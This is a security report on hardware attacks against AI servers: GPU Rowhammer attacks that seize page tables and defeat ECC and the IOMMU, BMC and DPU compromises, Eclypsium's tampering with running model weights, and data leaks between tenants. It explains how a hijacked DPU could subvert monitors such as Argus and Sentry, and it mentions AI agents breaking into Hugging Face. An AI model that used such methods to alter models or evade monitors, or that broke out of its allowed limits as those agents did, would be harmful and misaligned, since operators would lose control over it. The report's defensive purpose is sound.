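The attacks published in spring 2026 changed page tables instead of models. Because these tables are in GPU memory, an attacker can flip bits in them too, and the hardware follows an altered entry as if the driver had written it.

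Suppose an entry in the attacker's own page table maps an address to physical page 5, which is 0101 in binary. If a bit flip changes that number to 0111, the address now leads to page 7. If page 7 holds another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker's program can edit that table as if it were ordinary data. It can then point its addresses at any location in the card's memory.

This works only if a page table lies beside rows that the attacker can read. In their work on GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found that the driver at first keeps page tables in an area well away from users' data. Once that area is full, the driver places new tables in the same pool of memory that it gives to users. A program can fill the first area by making many small allocations, then free a vulnerable piece of memory just as the driver needs space for another table. The separation was apparently a side effect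 of how the driver allocates memory, not a security measure.

An attacker who controls the page tables can read every other user's data on the card. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this on an A6000 that several programs used in turn. They stole secret keys from cuPQC, an NVIDIA library for quantum-resistant encryption, which holds the keys in GPU memory while it works. The theft succeeded in just 44 of 1,000 runs, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Lin and colleagues also copied the weights of a language model.

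In another test, the researchers altered a single instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that performs matrix calculations for many AI programs. The accuracy of image-recognition models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 categories. The change affected every model that used the library but left the weights intact, so checking only the model file would not reveal it.

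### From the GPU to the host

GPU page tables can also point to host memory, so an attacker who controls one can make the GPU read and write that memory by DMA unless the IOMMU blocks the access.

Two of the attacks require the IOMMU to be off. *GDDRHammer* (Hu et al.) gained access to all of the host's memory in an average of 63.2 seconds over 100 trials, apparently not counting the time spent finding a usable bit flip. *GeForge* (Wan, Guo et al.) altered an entry one level higher in the page table, which made the GPU accept an entire forged table. This attack also gained root access on the host.

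Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings, the options that control how a computer starts. A server may well be running without it even though no administrator chose to turn it off.

GPUBreach works even when the IOMMU is on. Lin and colleagues used their control of the GPU to change data structures in host memory that the GPU shares with NVIDIA's driver. The IOMMU has to let the GPU access this memory. The driver used the changed values without checking them, which made it write outside the intended area of kernel memory. The researchers then opened a command line as root.

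The driver made the harmful write on the CPU, whose writes the IOMMU does not check. The GPU itself never wrote to a forbidden address. Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, attributed this last step to memory-safety bugs in the driver, The Hacker News (2026) reported. These bugs are the same kind of error as ordinary driver flaws, but the bad input comes from the GPU instead of a program on the host.

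The attack doesn't require a shared GPU, so a company that uses its GPUs only for its own work may still be vulnerable. Any program with access to the GPU could gain root privileges, including one that an intruder has planted in an ordinary user's account. As with ordinary driver flaws, the attacker gains little if the driver runs inside a virtual machine that has the entire GPU.

### Five attacks compared

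*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) describes the newest attack. The attack produced far more bit flips than earlier ones and was the first to defeat ECC, the error correction that NVIDIA had recommended.

| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per GB | Did ECC stop it? | Did the IOMMU protect the host? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (July 2025) | One A6000 | 16 | Yes | Not tested, as the attack stayed on the GPU | Ruined the accuracy of AI models |
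| GDDRHammer (spring 2026) | 16 of 17 A6000s | 758 | Yes | Yes | Access to all host memory |
| GeForge (spring 2026) | A6000 and RTX 3060 | 18 on the A6000 | Yes | Yes | Root on the host |
| GPUBreach (spring 2026) | A6000 | 45 | Yes | No | Stolen keys and weights, root on the host |
| GPUThor (August 2026) | A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | 72,768 to 377,552 | No, on the A6000 | Not against silent errors | Crashes, root on the host |

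The bit-flip rates come from a few banks on each card, scaled up to a gigabyte. GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per gigabyte is based on eight actual flips. Rates also vary widely between cards of the same model. In a six-hour test on 16 vulnerable A6000s, Hu and colleagues found rates from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte, with an average of 1,032.

Wan and colleagues found more than 1,100 bit flips on the GeForce RTX 3060, a common desktop card. They tried to activate the rows next to the target more often than the decoy rows, a technique that had greatly increased the number of flips on CPUs. Lin and colleagues doubt that the neighboring rows were activated more often, because the GPU combines repeated requests for the same data, so many of the extra reads would never have reached the memory chip. GeForge's low flip rate on the A6000 supports this explanation.

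GPUThor avoids that problem by spreading the reads across different groups of threads and different parts of each row. It also exploits target row refresh acting less often on these cards than earlier researchers had assumed. Together, these let it activate the important rows up to 6.6 times as intensely as GPUHammer. Its highest bit-flip rate is fairly close to the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that a leading CPU attack reached on DDR4.

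### What ECC can and can't correct

An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits with the data so that the hardware can repair or at least detect small errors. The type on NVIDIA's workstation cards corrects one flip in a block and detects two. A very simple code with the same properties stores every bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111:

- If one bit of 0000 flips, the result might be 0001. This is closer to 0000 than to 1111, so the hardware restores the original.
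- If two bits flip, the result might be 0011, which is equally close to both. The hardware can tell that something is wrong but not what the original was, so it reports an error.
- If three bits flip, the result might be 0111. This looks like 1111 with one error, so the hardware "corrects" it to 1111. The program receives a 1 instead of a 0 and no warning.

Real error-correcting codes need much less extra memory. Lin and colleagues infer that the A6000 protects each 16-byte block with one extra byte. The code checks each block separately, so an attacker needs at least two bit flips in the same block.

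This explains why ECC stopped the earlier attacks. A gigabyte holds about 67 million blocks of 16 bytes. GDDRHammer produced 758 flips. If that many landed at random in a gigabyte, the expected number of blocks with two flips would be about 0.004, or one for every five 48 GB A6000s. But this number grows with the square of the number of flips, so GPUThor's 114,488 flips per gigabyte on the same card should produce about 98 such blocks. Lin and colleagues found 53 in the half gigabyte they tested, close to the 49 expected by chance.

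### GPUThor with ECC off

Lin and colleagues first counted multiple flips with ECC turned off, to see how many would be too much for it. They tested four banks on each card and found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three:

| Card | Flips per GB | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips | Time to root, GPUHammer's method | Time to root, GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |
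| A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

The attack times also appear to be for cards with ECC off. The attacks in both columns use GPUBreach's method of gaining root access and differ only in how they flip bits. Most of the time saved comes from a faster search for a usable flip, which must fall in the part of a page-table entry that holds the page number. On the A6000, that search time fell from more than 20 hours to about 20 seconds. The final step took less than half a minute with either bit-flipping method.

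A cloud provider might notice a customer hammering memory for 21.9 hours, or the customer's session might end before the attack finishes. An attack that takes about a minute could easily be over before anyone reacts.

### GPUThor with ECC on

Lin and colleagues could test ECC only on the A6000, because the cloud provider hosting the other three cards gave customers no way to turn it on. In four banks of the A6000, they caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct, and one that it miscorrected without warning.

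Each detected error crashes the GPU, which stops every program running on it and makes it unusable until an administrator resets it. Lin and colleagues caused about one crash an hour. Based on an average recovery time of 0.3 hours for cloud servers, they estimate that a sustained attack would make the server unavailable for about five and a half hours a day. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports a crash every two hours, but Lin and colleagues' own measurement is more reliable.

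The crashes also use up the card's spare memory rows. After a detected error, the GPU replaces the faulty row with a spare, and each bank has eight spares. The ninth error in one bank triggers a report that the card is defective. Reaching that point took less than 18 hours on the A6000. The card then qualifies for replacement under NVIDIA's policy, so a dishonest owner could use Rowhammer to obtain a new one.

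To get root, an attacker must avoid the crash or act before it happens, and Lin and colleagues did both. The silent error didn't stop any program, so they continued with GPUBreach's method and became root on the host with both ECC and the IOMMU enabled.

The other method exploits the delay in responding to detected errors. NVIDIA's GPUs take about 10 milliseconds to stop running programs after such an error, and during that time the hardware still follows the corrupted page table. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for the attack. The researchers needed less than a millisecond to change the host's record of their program's rights, and they kept root after the GPU crashed. This worked only with the IOMMU off, since there was too little time to use GPUBreach's route through the driver. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had already located that record by another technique.

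Both methods required about four days of preparation to find suitable errors without crashing the card. The attack then took under two minutes. ECC is still worth having because it turns a one-minute attack into one that takes days, and because an administrator may notice the repeated errors.

According to the paper, the A6000 was the only card on which Lin and colleagues gained root with ECC on, and they counted the 387 double flips with ECC off. The Next Web instead reports that ECC was on for those flips and that GPUThor gained root on all four cards with it on. The A5000 may well be easier to attack, since it had far more double flips and both triple flips, but nobody has shown this.

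The result with both defences on depends on a single silent error on one card. If flips landed at random at the measured rate, an entire A6000 would have only about three blocks with triple flips, so finding one in a search of just four of its roughly 384 banks may have been lucky. Real flips may cluster more than this estimate assumes, but it suggests that an attacker facing another A6000 might have to search for much longer than four days.

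### NVIDIA's advice and the driver's trust in the GPU

NVIDIA recommended ECC in its first notice on GPU Rowhammer, in July 2025. The notice described the attack on an A6000 with ECC off, according to *Rowhammer Is Coming For Your NVIDIA HPC Cards* (Hellstrom, 2025). The advice was sound against GPUHammer and would also have stopped the three attacks of spring 2026. But ECC was unlikely to be a lasting defense, because researchers had already defeated it on several generations of CPU memory. Before GPUThor appeared, Hu and colleagues had called it a stopgap.

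Many operators also had reason to leave ECC off, because on GDDR6 cards it takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues report in GPUBreach that the two cloud providers they found renting out A6000s and A4000s had ECC off by default.

NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026, after GPUThor. According to OSG's (2026) summary, it now advises operators to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. NVIDIA considers neither ECC nor a driver update sufficient by itself. It has assigned no CVE number, so a company that relies on a vulnerability scanner may never receive a warning, and GPUThor won't appear in counts of AI vulnerabilities.

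According to OSG, NVIDIA also advises that a properly configured IOMMU can block or greatly limit the demonstrated route to root on the host. This is true of GDDRHammer, GeForge and the GPUThor attack that uses detected errors, which write directly to host memory that the IOMMU would protect. But GPUBreach and the GPUThor attack that uses a silent error both gained root with the IOMMU on.

The IOMMU is enough to protect the host only if the driver checks the data it gets from the GPU. Suppose the GPU and the driver share a list, and the GPU can write the number of entries in it. If an attacker changes that number from 10 to 10,000, the IOMMU will allow the write because the GPU is permitted to write to that address. A driver that uses the number without checking it will continue past the end of the list into other parts of the kernel's memory. Comparing the number with the list's actual size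 lets the driver reject it, so the attacker controls the GPU but not the host.

That trust was reasonable when only NVIDIA's firmware could write those values, but once a tenant's program can take over the GPU's page tables, the GPU should be trusted no more than the tenant.

It is unclear how far NVIDIA has corrected this. Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to the company on 11 November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. GPUBreach's route through the driver still worked in their tests before they reported GPUThor on 29 April 2026, though those tests may have used an older driver. NVIDIA can correct the driver errors that let an attacker use bit flips to gain root access on a host with the IOMMU on. The Next Web's claim that there can be no patch without new hardware is right only about the flips themselves.

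### Which cards are at risk

The confirmed cards are all from NVIDIA's 2020 Ampere generation and use GDDR6 memory. All except the RTX 3060 are workstation cards, not the ones large AI developers use to train their models.

GDDR6 by itself doesn't make a card vulnerable to the known attacks. Hu and colleagues found no bit flips on eight workstation cards from the newer Ada generation. GPUThor found none on several other GPUs, including the A10 (an Ampere server card with GDDR6) and the newer L4 and L40. OSG, whose members have used A10s and the older RTX 2080 Ti, notes that NVIDIA hasn't confirmed either card as vulnerable.

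These results do not establish that the cards without flips are immune to Rowhammer. Lin and colleagues tested only 1 GB of memory on each of the other GPUs, using methods developed for the A-series workstation cards. They suggest that the cards without flips may have a different form of target row refresh, which a more sophisticated attack might defeat. The A6000 also seemed highly resistant in 2025, when it produced eight flips in 30 hours.

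Nobody has shown a Rowhammer flip on a GPU with HBM. GPUThor tested only one such card, the A30. But researchers using special test equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, so HBM2 isn't immune. The Next Web reports that GPUThor found no flips on GDDR7 either, but GPUThor's list of tested cards doesn't include one with GDDR7.

Hellstrom notes that NVIDIA's newer Hopper and Blackwell cards have ECC built into the memory chips and turned on by default. This makes Rowhammer attacks harder, though similar protection on DDR5 memory hasn't stopped them on CPUs. It can also make attacks harder to study, because the chip corrects some bit flips before anyone can see them.

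The A100 is the most important open case, because many data centres use it. Its ECC also corrects one flip and detects two, so Lin and colleagues argue that a triple flip in the wrong place would still let an attacker become root. The A100 can limit a detected error to the program that caused it, which would protect other tenants from most of the crashes but wouldn't help against a silent error. The attack has not yet been demonstrated on an A100, and it assumes that an attacker can cause flips in the card's HBM. The Next Web reports that, according to NVIDIA, no flips appeared on cards with HBM2e, which some A100s use.

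The researchers worked on cards that they owned or rented, so their results show that the attacks are possible, not that criminals are using them. However, code for GPUHammer, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach is public, and the GPUThor team planned to release its own on 15 November 2026. Public code makes the attacks easier to repeat because an attacker wouldn't have to work out the memory layout, which took much of the researchers' effort.

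### Lasting fixes

The quickest improvement would be for NVIDIA's driver to check every size, address and index that it reads from memory the GPU can write. Companies could install the updated driver on cards they already own, and it would close the known route to the host when the IOMMU is on. It wouldn't stop an attacker from stealing or altering other users' data on the GPU, because that doesn't require access to the host. The driver might also close the 10-millisecond gap if it stopped programs sooner after a detected error.

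Hu and colleagues recommend keeping page tables physically apart from users' data, so that reading one can't disturb the other. NVIDIA could probably do this in the driver too. It would block all the attacks that depend on page tables, but a bit flip could still damage another tenant's model, as GPUHammer did. The driver would also need to know which rows are physically adjacent. Hu and colleagues found that the order of rows on the chip doesn't match the order of their addresses, so leaving a gap of one or two addresses wouldn't be enough. Making the placement of page tables unpredictable would be less demanding, but it would only make the attack harder, not impossible.

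Preventing the bit flips themselves requires hardware changes. Target row refresh fails because it can track only a few rows. Per-row activation counting solves this by giving every row its own counter. When a row's count nears the limit, the chip makes the memory controller pause so that the neighbouring rows can be refreshed. Attackers can't use decoy rows to push another row's count out of the chip's memory. The counters take up extra space on every chip, and the pauses could slow programs that use memory heavily.

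A simpler defence, refresh management, counts activations for an entire bank and gives the chip extra time for refreshes when the bank is busy. It is already part of the GDDR6 standard, but it only helps if manufacturers use it. Hu and colleagues cite studies that found that CPUs with DDR5 memory still didn't use the DDR5 version years after it was introduced.

Stronger codes could correct or detect more flips in each block, and some servers already use one that tolerates the failure of an entire memory chip. But stronger codes take up more memory and bandwidth, and the present ECC already has enough overhead that some GPU operators leave it off. GPUThor also shows the limit of choosing a code based on known attacks, since the number of flips per gigabyte on the same model of card rose more than 7,000-fold in just over a year.

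Existing cards will never get the hardware fixes, but their owners can turn on ECC and the IOMMU, install driver fixes and control who can run programs on each card. They can also monitor the count of corrected errors, which rises sharply during an attack, although on the A6000 it largely stops increasing after a few thousand.

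## Attacks through management controllers and network processors

A Rowhammer attacker has to run a program on the GPU, but someone who can send traffic to a server's BMC or DPU may not need an account on the server. A BMC's remote administration functions give it control of the host, and a DPU can read and write the host's memory by DMA unless something like the IOMMU prevents it.

The host's security software can detect little of what happens on management controllers and network processors, because they run their own software elsewhere on the board. If an intruder restarts a server through its baseboard management controller (BMC), the host's logs may show only an unexplained restart.

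The BMC and DPU also keep their firmware in their own storage, so reinstalling the host's operating system doesn't change it. An attacker who alters that firmware can therefore keep access after the owner wipes the disk. This is a particular problem for companies that rent out whole servers, because the next customer gets the same BMC. Eclypsium, a company that sells tools for checking firmware, described this risk in 2019 and called it Cloudborne. It has also warned that an attacker with a backdoor in the BMC of an NVIDIA DGX server could control the models on the machine, their training data and their answers.

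Criminals have used firmware this way at least once. Researchers have documented iLOBleed, malware that hides in the firmware of an older HPE management controller, and linked it to destructive attacks on servers.

### Exposed BMCs and weak passwords

Lava, the company that found the exposed GPU monitors, also looked for BMCs on the public internet. On 6 May 2026 it found 36,872 that answered over IPMI, a common protocol for managing servers remotely. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026), 24,650 of them would give anyone, without a login, a value calculated from an account's password. An attacker can then test password guesses against that value on another machine, so the BMC records no failed logins.

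This weakness, CVE-2013-4786, is part of the design of IPMI 2.0. *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes Dell's advisory, which offers no patch. A strong password makes the leaked hash useless, but Lava estimated that it could recover about a third of the passwords using public word lists or predictable factory formats.

Even a unique factory password can be too weak. Supermicro, whose servers are common in GPU data centres, prints a different password on each chassis, but always uses ten capital letters. That allows about 141 trillion combinations, and Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. Lava tested two current servers at a US company that rents out GPU machines and permits such testing. Both still had passwords in the factory format, and Lava recovered them. The rental company closed the exposure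 after Lava reported it.

In August 2026 HD Moore, co-founder of the network security company runZero, presented 123 vulnerabilities in BMCs from eight vendors, most of them unpatched. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that these raised the share of BMCs an attacker could get into without cracking a password from about 12% to about a third on companies' internal networks, and from 8% to 21% on the internet. The internal figures come from runZero's customers, who may not be typical. Some of the affected machines held a million dollars' worth of GPUs behind a web login with no password.

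One of the flaws Moore described let an attacker log in as any user in OpenBMC, open-source firmware used in products including Supermicro's newest servers and NVIDIA's BlueField cards. runZero announced critical OpenBMC flaws in September in *Lights Out* (todb, 2026). Because the vendors share the code, one mistake can affect all of them, and each has to deliver the fix to its own customers.

Many owners probably never meant to put their BMCs on the internet. On some servers, the host and the BMC share a network port, and Moore explains that a BMC that loses its settings may request an address on whatever network that port is connected to. Other owners expose their BMCs for convenience. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) describes a data-centre technician who suggested giving the columnist's BMC a public address in case something went wrong.

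### CVE-2024-54085

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the baseboard management controller (BMC) firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. Anyone who could reach the BMC's web interface could bypass the login. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. According to a news report that WLUG, a Linux users' group, copied to its mailing list, Eclypsium also published code that a remote attacker could use to create an administrator account.

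By late June attackers were using the flaw, and CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. News reports described it as the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. This is the best evidence that attackers exploit flaws in BMCs as well as guessing their passwords, but there is no public account of who the victims were or whether their servers had GPUs.

A BMC fix can take a long time to arrive because, like a fix for a phone's GPU driver, it has to go through the device's manufacturer. The owner may not know that AMI wrote the firmware, since the server usually carries another company's name.

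### NVIDIA's attack on a BMC

NVIDIA's offensive security team studied a version of AMI's firmware common in data centres. The team's paper, *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits.

At least one of these flaws required no account, because a memory error in the login code let the team run its own program on the BMC. Other flaws required an account, but the firmware made one easier to get. Its response times revealed which usernames existed, and the old IPMI weakness then let an attacker guess their passwords offline. The firmware encrypted its stored passwords but kept the keys next to them. It also lacked several memory-error protections that are standard on ordinary computers.

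The team then used the BMC's remote console to change how the host started and open a command line without a host password. Secure boot, which checks the digital signatures of start-up software so the computer can refuse to run a version an attacker has changed, was off on that machine. Even if it had been on, an attacker could have used the BMC to turn it off, unless the owner had set a password on the host's firmware settings.

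A second route probably gets around that password too. The BMC could write directly to the chip that stores the host's firmware and settings, and the team used this access to disable secure boot. An attacker who did the same could install malicious start-up software that runs before the operating system and its security tools. Wiping the disk wouldn't remove malicious software stored in the firmware chip.

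AMI patched the flaws and coordinated fixes with its customers, and NVIDIA issued its own CVE numbers to speed up the response. The study covered only one firmware package, so other BMCs may not have the same access to the host's firmware. However, BMCs are designed to change the host's settings and update its firmware, so an attacker with a stolen administrator password can do much of the same damage without exploiting a flaw.

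### Flaws in BlueField

NVIDIA designed BlueField to resist malicious firmware. When the card starts, permanent code in the chip checks a signing key against a value that the manufacturer fused into the hardware, and each piece of software then checks the next. The last stages include the DPU's own secure boot, which detects tampering with boot loaders and important operating system files, according to NVIDIA's *UEFI Secure Boot*.

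Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael defeated that late stage on the BlueField-3. They presented a secure-boot bypass in *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a talk at the 2026 CanSecWest security conference, and used it to build the first known DPU bootkit, malware that loads before the operating system. They then used DMA from the DPU to attack the host's memory. The checks that start from the fused value come earlier, so they may have worked as intended. An attacker would probably need extensive control of the DPU before installing a bootkit, in which case its main use would be to keep that control after a restart.

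An attacker might get that first foothold through CVE-2026-65094, a vulnerability in the software that lets a BlueField-3 act as a network card for virtual machines. NVIDIA disclosed it in July 2026 and scored it 9.0, partly because the damage can extend beyond the vulnerable component. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* explains that a virtual machine user with few privileges could send a malicious message that writes data of their choice to a chosen place in memory, which could let them run their own code.

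This flaw is more serious for a cloud provider than its score suggests, because the attacker can be an ordinary customer with no access to the management network. Running each customer in a separate virtual machine, a standard defense against container escapes, doesn't help because the DPU handles messages from inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA found the flaw itself, released fixes for all four supported versions and knew of no attacks. Nobody has publicly combined this flaw with the bootkit or with a DMA attack on the host.

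### Eclypsium's model-tampering demonstration

Eclypsium showed in October 2026 what an attacker might do with that access to memory. Its researchers changed a model's weights while the model was running on an NVIDIA platform, according to the CNN article *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). In one test, the altered model gave a far higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

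The attacker generally has to be on a network that can reach a DPU or a BMC, and the server's owner must have left certain security settings off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the machine's memory. The researchers say this takes less than a minute and that the user notices nothing. That presumably doesn't include the time needed to take control of the DPU, which could be much longer.

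CNN's article doesn't name the settings, but the IOMMU is very likely one of them. NVIDIA told CNN that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, called it fundamentally the same as any other DMA attack. The IOMMU is off by default, so an owner could meet this condition without doing anything unusual.

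The GPU attacks that damaged AI models mostly made them useless, which an owner would soon notice. Eclypsium's altered model, however, still gave plausible answers. The model file on disk was intact, so restarting the model from it should remove the altered weights, but an attacker who still controlled the DPU could change the weights again.

Picking the right weights to change also takes some skill. An attacker who knows which model the victim runs, and can get a copy, could work out the changes in advance. If the model is private, the attacker might first have to copy it from the server's memory. Eclypsium thinks states such as China, Russia and the US could carry out this kind of targeted attack.

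Eclypsium's report also warns that a subtle change to a model that writes software could make it choose an unsafe dependency or weaken the checks on security certificates (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). A company might then put the flawed code into its own products. This scenario is hypothetical, and the published accounts describe only the Taiwan and chest-pain answers as results. They don't give a success rate or show how the changes affected the model's other answers, so it is hard to know how reliably an attacker could control a model this way.

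The host is the easiest target, according to Geller's account of the report. An attacker with root on the host can change a model without using the DPU. Attacking through the DPU is more useful to someone who can't break into the host or wants to avoid its security software.

NVIDIA told CNN that it had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry didn't already know. That is fair about the method, because DMA attacks are old, but "hypothetical" is an odd word for something the researchers carried out. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), Eclypsium's own post, describes NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration. Eclypsium replied to CNN that the protections work only if owners configure and use them properly. The two positions are compatible, and the practical question is how many owners have the protections on, for which neither company gave a figure.

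Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) offers the US military a product for detecting this kind of tampering and claims that no competitor can do the whole job. Eclypsium also belongs to NVIDIA's programme for start-ups, and NVIDIA sells the DPUs. Because both companies have a commercial interest, the outside reviews are useful. FitzPatrick saw no reason to doubt the results, and Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit organisation, called the method a fairly general way to attack modern infrastructure.

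### DPUs as security monitors

NVIDIA also sells BlueField as a way to catch intruders. Its DOCA Argus software runs on the DPU and reads selected parts of the host's memory by DMA to identify which programs are running, which files they open and which connections they make. NVIDIA argues that this is safer than security software on the host, because an intruder who takes over the host can't switch Argus off. A related product uses the DPU to control which programs may open which files. Every computing and storage system in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform contains a BlueField-4.

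NVIDIA extended this approach to AI agents with its Open Agent Safety Platform, announced on 28 September 2026 after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The platform includes OpenShell, open-source software that limits which files, networks and tools an agent can use, and Sentry, which monitors agents from a chip. ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* reports that Sentry can stop and quarantine an agent that exceeds its limits. More than 100 companies were using the platform at launch, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026). NVIDIA says the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but nobody has tested that claim against the agents involved.

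NVIDIA's announcement calls this "in-silicon" monitoring, the same term it uses for BlueField's security functions, so Sentry probably runs on the DPU as well.

A monitor outside the host is a good idea for the reason NVIDIA gives, but Argus relies on the same kind of access to host memory that Eclypsium's attack used. An attacker who takes over the DPU takes over the monitor too, gaining its view of the host, and could send the security team false reassuring reports. NVIDIA's description assumes that the DPU itself stays secure. So does Armada's *Secure and Measured Boot*, which describes a product that uses a BlueField-3 to check a server before letting it join the network. The secure-boot bypass and CVE-2026-65094 give reason to doubt that assumption, at least for cards without the latest fixes.

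Limiting the DPU's memory access reduces this risk but can also interfere with monitoring. An IOMMU that blocks the DPU from the kernel's memory would prevent Argus from inspecting that memory. Read-only access would be a better compromise, because it would let the monitor work while preventing the DPU from changing a model. A hijacked DPU could still copy any models, keys and prompts it could read. The host's kernel normally controls the IOMMU, so an intruder with root on the host might be able to block the monitor's access to memory.

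For most companies, a monitor on an up-to-date DPU is probably still better than none. Attackers have broken into the software on AI servers many times, whereas the known attacks on DPUs come from researchers. But the owner has to protect the DPU as carefully as the host, and a company that doesn't use the DPU's security functions has less reason to give it wide access to memory.

### Defences for BMCs and DPUs

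The most useful step for BMCs is to put them on a separate management network, as NVIDIA recommends, through a port that the host doesn't share. This keeps outsiders from reaching a BMC even if it has a flaw like CVE-2024-54085, but the owner has to pay for extra ports and cabling and maintain a secure way for administrators to get in. The separate network also doesn't stop a customer from attacking a DPU from inside a virtual machine.

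It also doesn't stop an attacker who already has root on the host, because many servers let the host send commands to its BMC over an internal channel without a BMC password. An intruder could use that channel to keep access after the owner cleans the host. Moore recommends turning the channel off where administrators don't need it, although some management tools would then stop working.

Each BMC also needs its own long, random password in place of the factory one. A random password of 16 upper- and lower-case letters and digits would take tens of billions of years to guess at the speed Lava estimated for Supermicro's factory passwords, which makes the IPMI leak harmless in practice. Using a different password for each BMC also prevents one stolen password from opening every server. Owners who can use Redfish, a newer management standard, can turn IPMI off. Passwords don't protect against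 flaws that bypass the login, so those flaws need firmware updates.

Signed firmware prevents a device from installing or starting software that the vendor didn't approve, as long as the signature-checking code has no flaw. The BlueField bypass shows why owners shouldn't rely on it alone. With measured firmware, the device also records a fingerprint of each piece of software as it starts. The owner can compare these fingerprints with the expected values, ideally using a report signed by the chip (attestation). This can reveal changed firmware even when the signature check failed to block it, but it may miss an attacker who takes over running firmware without changing the stored copy.

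To limit what a DPU can do to the host, the owner should turn on the IOMMU and allow the card to reach only the memory it needs. This should block the kind of attack that Eclypsium demonstrated. However, an attacker who controls the BMC may be able to turn the IOMMU off by changing the host's BIOS settings and restarting the server, so this defence protects the host much less if the BMC is exposed. An unexpected restart or a changed setting is a warning sign, and NVIDIA advises owners to monitor BMC logins and changes to the BMC's firmware and configuration.

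Companies that rent out whole servers should check the firmware before each new customer, or reinstall it from a trusted copy. Eclypsium sells a service that compares a server's firmware with a database of more than 15 million known images. Checks leave expensive machines idle for a while, and they can't detect tampering that a customer reverses before leaving. They also need a source of information other than the suspect device, because a compromised BMC could report that its firmware is unchanged. Customers usually can't inspect the BMC themselves, so they should ask the provider which firmware it checks between rentals, and how.

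## Data leaks between users of the same chip

A tenant may be able to learn about another tenant's work without taking over the host, the BMC or the DPU. Some chips have left one program's data in memory for the next program to read. Others leak information through a side channel, an indirect clue such as how long an operation takes. In most known cases, the attacker only needs permission to run ordinary programs on the same hardware.

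### Data left in memory

An operating system normally clears memory before giving it to a new program, so that the program can't read what the last one left there. GPUs haven't always done this. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) describes a cloud customer who starts a virtual machine just after another customer has shut theirs down, then copies what remains in the GPU's memory. The GPU stays powered on between the two rentals, so the data survives. Giving each customer a whole card doesn't prevent this, because customers still use the same card one after the other.

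*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) reports the best-known case, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google confirmed that the flaw also affected some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their products were not affected, and the researchers found no leak in two Intel GPUs.

The flaw concerned local memory, a small, fast store that a group of GPU cores uses for numbers it needs repeatedly. The affected GPUs didn't clear it between one program's calculations and the next, so an attacker could run a short program that copied whatever was left there. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each copy yielded about 5.5 MB, roughly the chip's entire local memory. The copies added up to 181 MB over a single query to a language model with seven billion weights.

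Most of the leaked data was intermediate results, which the attacker had to turn into text. They first identified the model from patterns in the data, then looked for the input to the model's last layer, which determines the next word. That layer's weights were too large to steal in full, but anyone could download them if the model was public. With the input and the weights, the attacker could repeat the last step of the calculation and read the victim's answer with few errors, even from another container. This method wouldn't work on a private model unless the attacker already had its weights.

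By February 2024, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, though a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked when the researchers retested it in January. Qualcomm had a firmware fix for some devices, Imagination had updated its driver software, and AMD was still looking into possible fixes.

LeftoverLocals therefore posed little risk to a company that used only NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect that NVIDIA had learned from earlier research that found similar leaks on its cards. Other researchers have found uncleared data in the registers (the tiny memory stores next to each core) of some NVIDIA products, so companies can't safely assume that every part of a chip is cleared.

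### GATEBLEED and power saving

Side channels work even if the chip clears all its memory. The attacker runs a program, measures the program's behavior, and infers what the victim is doing to the hardware they share.

In *GATEBLEED* (2025), Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues at North Carolina State University used this approach on AMX, an AI accelerator for matrix calculations that Intel builds into the cores of its recent Xeon server CPUs. To save power, the CPU switches AMX off in stages when no program is using it. They found that one AMX instruction takes about 50 clock cycles if the unit has just been in use, but up to 20,000 if it has been idle for a while. An attacker on the same core can therefore time an AMX instruction to tell whether another program used the unit recently.

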